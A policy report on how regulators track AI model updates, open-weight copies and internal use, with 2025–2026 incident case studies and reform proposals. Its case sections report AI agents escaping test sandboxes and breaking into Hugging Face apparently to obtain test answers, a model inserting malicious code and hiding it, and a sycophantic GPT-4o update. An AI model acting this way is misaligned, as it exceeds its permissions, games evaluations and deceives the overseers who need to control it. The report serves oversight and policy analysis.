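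The chance of a false match can be extremely low. Suppose Heron's developer trains it to answer each of ten secret prompts with a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and the tester declares a match only if a model gets at least three right. An unrelated model would guess each word correctly about one time in 1,000, so its chance of getting three or more right is about 120 × (1/1,000)³, or one in eight million.

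How well the fingerprint survives depends on the later training. If each answer has a 60% chance of surviving a fine-tune, at least three of the ten will survive about 99% of the time. If the chance is only 20%, the figure falls to about 32%. These calculations assume fine-tuning removes each answer independently. In practice, a heavy fine-tune might remove most of them together, so a missing fingerprint doesn't prove a product is unrelated.

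A fingerprint helps only if the developer added it before release, because developers can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator that relied on fingerprints would also depend on the developer to keep the list secret and hand it over when asked, possibly years later and from another country.

### Looking for three copies of Heron

A regulator might want to know whether an open-weight model exists, whether a particular product derives from it, and who is running it. How much of this the regulator can find out depends heavily on what people do with their copies.

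The firm in Lyon sells its exam-marking tool to schools under its own name. Officials know that Heron exists because its developer published it, and they can find the firm through its customers. If the firm hands over the tool's weights, officials can tell whether the tool descends from Heron by comparing the two models' weights. They can therefore learn all three facts even if the firm never registered the tool.

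A fraudster who uses a model on a rented server to write scam messages is harder to trace. Investigators have the messages, but they can't test the model until they find the server. If the fraudster has left it open to the internet, a scan might find it, and the hosting company might know who paid for it. Otherwise, investigators have to trace payments or email accounts, as they would with any other fraud. Once they have the model's files, they can easily identify which model it was derived from, but by then that may not matter much.

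A small employer who uses a downloaded model on an office computer to sort job applications may leave no evidence visible to outsiders. Download records show at most that someone at a particular IP address downloaded a model, and an internet scan finds nothing behind the office router. Officials would probably learn of this use only through an inspection or from an employee or rejected applicant.

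Officials can therefore keep a fairly complete list of the important open-weight models without much help from developers, because published models are easy to find. If they can get a product's weights, they can often establish whether it descends from one of those models. But they cannot use a census, scan or fingerprint to list who is running the copies.

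## Cases from 2025 and 2026

Officials can also learn about a model because something goes wrong with it. Since April 2025, companies have withdrawn a faulty update, lost control of models during tests and sold a product without naming the open-weight model it was built on. Several published accounts include dates, so readers can compare when the developer knew with when an authority did.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

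On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, under the same name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. A week later, OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update. By 27 April the company could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

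OpenAI didn't have to tell any authority, and officials presumably found out from the news. California and New York hadn't yet passed their laws, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until that August.

Today's registers would probably have missed the update too. New York's register contains no models, and the EU would have expected a new notification only if the update counted as a new model. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and a register that listed models by name would have shown the same entry throughout. A duty to report substantial modifications might not have helped either, because a company that expects a subtle change is unlikely to classify it as substantial, even when acting in good faith.

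### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of them got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part. Both models were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure everything they could do.

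The blog post and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give unusually precise dates. (Agents here are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own.)

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
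| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; hacking tests resume two days later | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI has not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says that it has told law enforcement | The public and the police, but not whose models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its models with the breach | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
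| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

The first authority known to have heard about the intrusion was therefore a law enforcement agency, which heard from the victim, Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible.

OpenAI had seen warning signs eight weeks before its announcement, a point also made in the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, which another team had observed in May. This makes it hard to give a single date on which the company knew, although reporting deadlines depend on one.

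No existing register would have shown the research model to the public. OpenAI (2026) described it as a prototype never meant for release, so California would not have required a public transparency report for it either. The EU might have received a confidential notification if the model counted as being on the market, but officials would then have known only that the model existed, not that it had got onto the internet.

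### Conflicting accounts of what Brussels knew

Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the incident "from a corporate blog," according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But three days after that article, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

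Both statements may be true, because the Commission doesn't necessarily pass such messages on to Parliament. If the officials were right, they probably had about a day's notice at most, because OpenAI connected its models with the breach on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. No published account suggests that the company told the Commission about the earlier warning signs when they occurred.

Two older incidents, both from May, came to light in September, and outsiders revealed at least one of them. Early that month, the press reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language website and used it as a message board. Agents had also used RubyGems, an online software registry, in ways that independent researchers described on 11 September as attempts to exploit security flaws. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could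 not confirm the researchers' claims.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the website incident to the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the website incident. The spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent something that didn't count as a formal report. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it knew about the RubyGems incident but had received no formal report of it.

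OpenAI may not have had to report either incident. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms. Hennis doubts that filling a dormant website with messages qualifies (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, but the Act doesn't require companies to report them. Information about near misses can still be valuable. If the AI Office had heard in May that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet, it could have asked about the company's test environments before July.

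### Testing the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the cases here.

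The table shows when a report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have been due, depending on when the clock started.

| Clock starts on | New York's 72 hours end on | California's 15 days end on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when the security tool raises an alarm | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, when the new alarm exposes the agents' activity | 22 July | 3 August |
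| 20 July, when OpenAI makes the connection with Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

With the earliest start, New York would have received the report 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and California might have received it during the break-in. With the latest start, OpenAI would not have had to report to either state until after its public announcement. The starting point therefore matters more than the length of the deadline. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings the report forward by 12 days, while starting the clock on 27 June instead of 20 July brings it forward by 23.

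An early start would be hard to justify under the laws as written. California defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count. New York's definition is similar.

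Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face case, so only the fourth kind plausibly applies. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking rather than their willingness to deceive the company, which supports treating the incident as reportable. OpenAI could answer that using a security flaw isn't the same as deception, or that the risk of a catastrophe had not risen materially. That answer would have been even stronger on 27 June, when there was an alarm inside the company's own network and no known victim.

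The public can't check what OpenAI decided, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

The EU's deadline is less precise. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But lawyers disagree about whether the duty applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that it probably did not, because the Act excludes testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but might not have to report future ones.

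The trade association Digital SME pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. This supports a duty to report, because a test of a released model is harder to describe as testing before release. If the internal prototype had broken into Hugging Face on its own, OpenAI would have had a better case for not reporting it, even though the damage could have been the same.

### Other models that escaped during tests

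Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo, Anthropic too had informed the Commission beforehand. The coverage doesn't establish how long Anthropic had known about the break-ins.

Meta took longer to disclose the Muse Spark 1.1 incident. According to MacCarthy, a setup error by an outside testing company let the model reach the internet. Meta released the model on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August, so customers could use it for almost four weeks before they learned of the incident. It is unclear when Meta found out, or whether it told an authority before the public.

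MacCarthy mentions that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and then to hide what it had done, during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is the only one of these cases in which a government body could observe the model directly, without needing a company to report the incident. The institute could do so because it had access to the model, not because of a register.

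OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now runs frontier training without live internet access. It is unclear when any authority learned of this. Counting from the start of the pause, the reporting deadline would have been 23 September in New York and 5 October in California. But limited internet access that caused no known harm would probably not count as a critical safety incident in either state, and neither state's incident rule mentions pauses. A company could therefore stop its most important work for 11 days because of a problem without having to report it to either state.

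### Composer 2 and Kimi K3

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it had started from. A user soon found an identifier in the software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake, as TechCrunch reported that month. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

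Cursor knew from the start which model it had built on, but any authority that took an interest probably learned this from social media, like everyone else. New York's register and the EU's database would not have shown it. China's rules come closest to doing so, because they require an app to name the filed model it runs on.

Composer 2 also appears to exceed the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. A Cursor employee wrote that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably count as the provider of a new general-purpose model in the EU, which the Commission expected to happen only rarely.

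There is much less evidence about Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot presented in July 2026. MacCarthy writes that it escaped from a test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, but did not break into anyone else's systems. This account is second-hand, appears in an opinion piece and gives no date for the escape.

If the researchers were running a downloaded copy, Moonshot may not have known about the escape until someone told the company. The researchers knew, but the EU's reporting duty for powerful models applies to the provider, not to everyone who tests a copy.

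### The AI Office asks for information

The AI Office could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion but before the public knew about the German website. Besides the fines and recalls described earlier, the Office can require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Stan notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

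The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August to providers of general-purpose models, including companies with no known incidents. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

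In October, the EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October, 85 days after OpenAI's announcement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded records about safety incidents from both companies, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

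By late November the European Commission was asking two of the best-known developers how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are sensible questions, but the first is basic, and the authority responsible for the most powerful models was still asking it four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

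Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations might settle whether the research exclusion covers such tests.

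The Office's capacity is limited. According to The Next Web, its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July and had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Officials knew what to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about because the incidents had come out, and they can't ask such specific questions about incidents they haven't heard of.

### What insiders know about unreleased models

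Anthropic published a report claiming that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The evaluation group METR, which saw some material that the public did not, assessed this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

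METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

The withheld material included examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though METR still agreed that the risk was low. A regulator who had only the published version would have overestimated the monitoring, and that kind of mistake will matter more as models become more capable. A short summary, like those California receives about internal use, could easily leave out such examples.

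Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

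This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's dated account of July, because outsiders can't examine the models or the tests. But if the companies did keep such models to themselves, California would depend on their confidential summaries, and so would New York from January.

### Comparing the cases

These cases can't show how often such incidents happen, because they are only the ones that became public. The RubyGems case came out after about four months, because independent researchers looked into it. Others may still be secret, but nobody can estimate how many from the public cases. OpenAI appears most often in the table below, perhaps because it has had more incidents, because it publishes more about them or because more people are watching it. Most of the dates come from the companies themselves.

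| Case | When the developer knew | When an authority knew, and how | Would a register have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | By 27 April, two days after the rollout | Probably from the news; no reporting duty yet | No; the name stayed the same |
| OpenAI agents on a German website, May 2026 | Unclear | By early September; accounts of a formal report conflict | No |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems, May 2026 | Unclear | By mid-September; no formal report to the EU | No |
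| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Warning signs from late May; the link on 20 July | Police by 16 July, from the victim; the Commission before 21 July, from OpenAI, according to officials | Not the incident; possibly the internal model, in the EU's confidential files |
| Claude models in three companies' systems, announced July 2026 | Unclear | Before 30 July, from Anthropic, according to Commission officials | No |
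| Muse Spark 1.1 test, disclosed August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; public on 5 August | No; at most the model, not the incident |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | By 20 September | Unclear | No |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | From the start | Probably from social media or the news | No, though China's rules would require a comparable app to name a filed model |
| Kimi K3 test escape, reported August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; researchers described it | No; at most the original model |

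## Options for seeing updates and internal use

In most of the 2026 cases, officials depended on a company, a victim, the press or outside researchers to tell them what had happened. While a model stays on its developer's servers, a regulator has two main ways to learn more before something goes wrong. It can require the developer to file more information or have someone independent look inside the company. Better filing is cheaper and quicker to introduce, but the regulator still has to rely on the developer's own account.

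### An entry for each version

The simplest reform would be to register each version of a model as well as its developer. New York's form has no field for a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal register with almost the same fields.

A developer would add an entry whenever it put new weights to real use, and would compare each version with the one it first registered. Heron's file might look like this, with invented figures:

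| | Registered version | Summer update | Staff version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code calculated from the weights | 7f3a | c91e | 20b8 |
| In use since | 3 March | 14 July | 2 October |
| Users | The public | The public | 300 engineers |
| Tools | Web search | Web search, running code | Company code, training runs |
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 200 | 24 | 31 | 88 |

Officials would learn from this file that the summer update happened and that the staff version exists. The rise from 24 to 31 tasks could easily be chance, but the rise to 88 is too large to be chance and would give them a reason to call the company.

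Officials could check the entries for public versions with the change detectors described earlier. A detector doesn't show whether a change matters, but if it flagged a change with no matching entry, officials would have reason to ask the developer about it. They couldn't check the staff version's entry this way. Hardware attestation could link that entry to the weights that ran, if the developer also used it on internal machines.

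Filing would take developers little work, because companies that run several versions of a model presumably track them already. The regulator's workload depends on what counts as real use. If 15 developers each started using one new version every week, the regulator would receive 780 entries a year. If they had to file every experimental variant, it would receive many thousands. The rule could cover versions that more than 50 employees use, plus any version that can change code or start training runs without a person approving each step. The second condition would cover a small team's overnight experiments.

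Companies could fairly object that officials would collect hundreds of forms and understand very little. A standard format would help, since software could flag entries with large changes and officials could read those and a random sample of the rest. But an entry can show only what the developer measured. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did not measure flattery, so an entry would have recorded the update's date but no worrying results.

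### Change-control plans for general models

A plan approved in advance would reduce the number of updates officials have to look at. Nobody can list everything a general model might be used for, so the plan would have to concentrate on a few serious dangers. Heron's developer might be allowed to retrain the model and add tools as long as every version solved fewer than 40 of the 200 hacking tasks and stayed below a similar limit for biological weapons. The summer update could then go ahead without a new review, but the staff version would need one.

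The regulator would learn the limits at the start, and later hear only about versions that exceeded them. It could rerun the tests on public versions, but would need access to the company to test internal ones. Most of the cost would fall on the regulator, which would need staff who could judge whether 40 is a sensible limit.

Developers would probably object that, because their models improve so quickly, every release would soon exceed the limit. Officials would have to revise the limits often, and companies would press for higher ones each time. Medical devices also provide little evidence, because the FDA's plans are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent faults.

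The FRONTIER Act would give officials a way to introduce such limits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those requirements could include a change-control plan, though the bill doesn't mention one.

### Notice when an internal model passes a threshold

A regulator could also ask companies to report an internal model only when it becomes powerful enough to matter. The threshold could be an amount of training compute, which officials can compare with a company's chip purchases and electricity use. But each model crosses a compute threshold only once. Heron had already passed 10^26 FLOP, so further training would trigger no new notice.

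A second threshold, such as one notice for every extra 10% of compute, would miss many updates. For Heron, 10% is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly three months of work for 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. Three days of training on the same chips would use about 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of Heron's original total. That could be enough to make the model much better at one thing, such as hacking.

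A rule that requires reporting when a model crosses a capability threshold could cover both updates and internal use. But a developer that doesn't test its internal models would have nothing to report, so the rule would need a testing schedule, perhaps one test before staff start using a model and another every month while training continues. An outside evaluator could repeat some of the tests, since a developer might use weak prompts or the model might hide its abilities.

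The two thresholds work better together, because officials can use compute to decide which companies to watch and capability to decide which models to ask about. Developers would worry about notices leaking, because competitors and foreign governments that learned an unreleased model had passed a hacking threshold would know which company to target.

### A review before staff use

Some companies already have internal checkpoints that a law could adopt. OpenAI's November 2026 account of how it manages frontier risk describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use.

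A law could require every large developer to hold such a review and to notify the regulator of its date, its conclusion and any conditions. The developer wouldn't need permission to go ahead. The requirement would help settle when testing ends and internal use begins, which the EU's AI Act leaves unclear. Officials could check the date against the developer's logs. If 1,000 engineers had used the model for a month before the review, the developer would have broken the rule.

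The review would require little extra from OpenAI, which already holds one. Other developers would have to set one up, and might object that the law was imposing a competitor's procedures on them.

A review held before staff start using a model might not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them at the time. A law written in response to those events would also need to require a check before a company tests a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

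Conditions can also change after the review. Kwon and Casper point out that staff may be able to rewrite an internal model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems, and that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. So a developer would have to repeat the review when it gave a model important new permissions.

The people who review the model work for a company that wants to use it. The New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A regulator that relied on the company's own review might not hear about such warnings.

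### From company promises to outside audits

Independent auditors could tell officials whether a company is doing what it said it would. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

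States have started to make outside checks possible. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which together create a state system for certifying independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors, as Lau and colleagues report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. A published framework gives an auditor a standard to apply. But an audit against a company's own framework shows only whether the company kept its promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

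The FRONTIER Act would therefore add a second kind of check for the biggest companies. Its duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new or substantially modified model it releases; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Also registration, a published safety framework, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and a yearly compliance audit |
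| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

If Heron's developer had earned $2 billion in each of the past three years, it would pass the $5 billion revenue test. It would count as very large only if it had also spent $10 billion on AI development.

The yearly audit covers compliance with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to officials.

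A licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill explicitly applies this assessment to internal use. The verifier can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for changes before officials see it.

The verifier must report at least every six months. By itself, that would be too slow for internal models. If a model spent six weeks in internal use before its release, there would be about a 77% chance (20 weeks out of 26) that the whole period fell between two reports. But the verifier must also report within seven days if it determines that new information, a new ability or a material change to a model has invalidated an earlier finding. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce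 within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Officials would get an outsider's opinion of models that the public has never seen. They could ask for the evidence behind it or order another assessment to check the findings. This is much more than California gets from its confidential summaries. But the verifier must apply a vague standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether they do.

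### Which companies and changes the bill would miss

A laboratory that sells almost nothing could be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act, however much it spends. Suppose it has raised $5 billion, spent it all building powerful models for its own research, and earned $40 million in three years. Because it doesn't meet the $50 million revenue condition, it wouldn't have to register, hire an auditor or send summaries of its internal use. A company that keeps its best models to itself is more likely than most to have low revenue, so this condition works against one of the bill's aims. Removing the revenue condition for developers with very high spending would fix most of the problem.

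The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small firms from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, officials would need Congress to bring those models under the rules.

Size thresholds are also the main answer to the objection that regulation favours large firms. If a compliance audit cost $3 million a year, it would take about 18% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large, which earns about $17 million a year. But the same company spends more than $330 million a year on AI development, and the audit would add less than 1% to that. The objection is much stronger for small companies, but the bill mostly does not apply to them.

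A different problem is that the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing model weights and adding a new feature. Heron's developer would therefore have to publish a new report when it released the weights, even though the weights had not changed.

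Retraining under the same name fits the definition less well. When Heron's developer replaced the weights in the summer, it changed the model but arguably not how the model was deployed. Giving the staff version new permissions might not count either, since the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Elsewhere, though, the bill lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which suggests that training can count. The Under Secretary would have to set criteria within 180 days, and could settle the question by stating that new weights count if they change the results of specified tests.

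The bill is stronger on incident reporting. It would require a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. That would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that an escape like the one in July needed no report.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The bill has not become law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face intrusion (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But in mid-September the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill, presumably this one, and suggested it might slip to the next year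 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

The bill does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses, but it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

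Assessments would take time to begin even if the bill passed quickly. If it became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules for verifiers would be due at the end of December. If the first licence followed six months later, the largest developers would have until the middle of 2029 to hire a verifier.

The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. Supporters want one national standard instead of differing state rules. A safety group complained that an earlier draft, from June, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and that draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no such time limit. If New York wanted to add model versions to its register after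 the bill passed, developers could argue that federal law forbade it.

### Verifiers who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. If six companies counted as very large and three verifiers had two clients each, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income. Each verifier would therefore have a reason to be lenient with both clients, even though its fee didn't depend on any particular finding.

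The bill partly addresses this. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose who funds them. They could lose their licences if they missed serious weaknesses. Congress's auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But such broad protection removes one of a private auditor's main reasons to be careful.

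The government might do better to assign verifiers itself and pay them from a fee on developers. Developers already have to cover the costs of New York's AI office, so the idea is plausible. Companies would lose control over who sees their secrets and would probably resist that more than the fee.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits twice a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. The EU's AI Office is exploring a closer form of supervision called embedded evaluation, in which independent experts get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027.

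The Office has not decided how this would work. Its questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models, logs of internal use and incident records, and whether they should hear in advance about new training methods. It also asks what evaluators could publish and when a company could delay or redact their findings.

Nuclear power provides a precedent: American regulators have inspectors at plants with real-time access to monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to give outside evaluators embedded access. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive made that commitment, but did not announce similar commitments.

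The Hugging Face case suggests that embedded evaluators could help catch problems if they had access across teams. Two OpenAI teams each had only part of the relevant information. An evaluator who could read both teams' records might have made the connection before the intrusion, but one who sat with only one team would probably have missed it. Access to withheld material also affected METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, so such access can matter even when the overall conclusion stays the same.

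The main difficulty is finding enough skilled people. Placing five evaluators at each of ten companies would take 50 people, while the AI Office's own unit for advanced models had 36 in July. The same experts also move between companies, governments and research groups. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the companies' reports. These moves are not improper, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year may not want to criticise it now. The AI Office is considering cooling-off periods and regular rotation for this reason.

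Embedded evaluators help a regulator only if they can tell it what they find. A voluntary agreement may let the company choose the evaluators, limit what they publish and end the arrangement. A law could require evaluators to report serious concerns directly to officials, as the FRONTIER Act does for licensed verifiers.

### Protection for staff who report concerns

Employees may know about problems that their company has left out of its filings and evaluators have missed. Protecting them from retaliation is inexpensive, and it doesn't require officials to know in advance what to ask for. If an engineer reports a problem and names the model, date and test, officials can request specific records.

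New York's law has no such protection, and California's covers only some safety staff. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection before passing the law, and this exclusion matters more as outside firms do more of the testing.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections either, so nothing in it would stop a company from firing an employee who reported a critical safety incident. Employees could report such incidents confidentially, as could any member of the public, but officials would only be required to review reports from developers.

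Companies worry that broader protection would encourage leaks, and that an employee might report an alarming result without knowing that another team had already explained it. A confidential channel to a regulator addresses most of the first concern, because the secrets don't become public. Because of the second, officials should investigate before they act. Staff reports are too unpredictable to replace regular filings, since officials can't assume that all is well just because nobody has complained.

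### Sharing confidential reports between states

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share developers' confidential safety reports through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of its financial regulator.

The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general choose to receive the incident reports, summaries and verifiers' reports that companies send to the federal government.

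States with no frontier AI law would gain the most from sharing reports. States that already receive reports could compare them and, for example, ask a developer why it described a model's internal use in its New York summary but not in its Californian one. Sharing would reveal nothing about a model that the developer had left out of both summaries.

Each extra copy also gives hackers another target. If 20 states each kept a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). A single shared platform could be easier to defend, but one breach might expose every company's reports.

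Officials could reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive material with the company and reading it there. The FRONTIER Act lets developers require their compliance auditors to do this, and lets them restrict note-taking. But if auditors can't take notes or copies away, officials will find it harder to check their work. For most purposes, states could share the fact that a model exists, its test results and the dates of its internal use, without details of how the company defends it.

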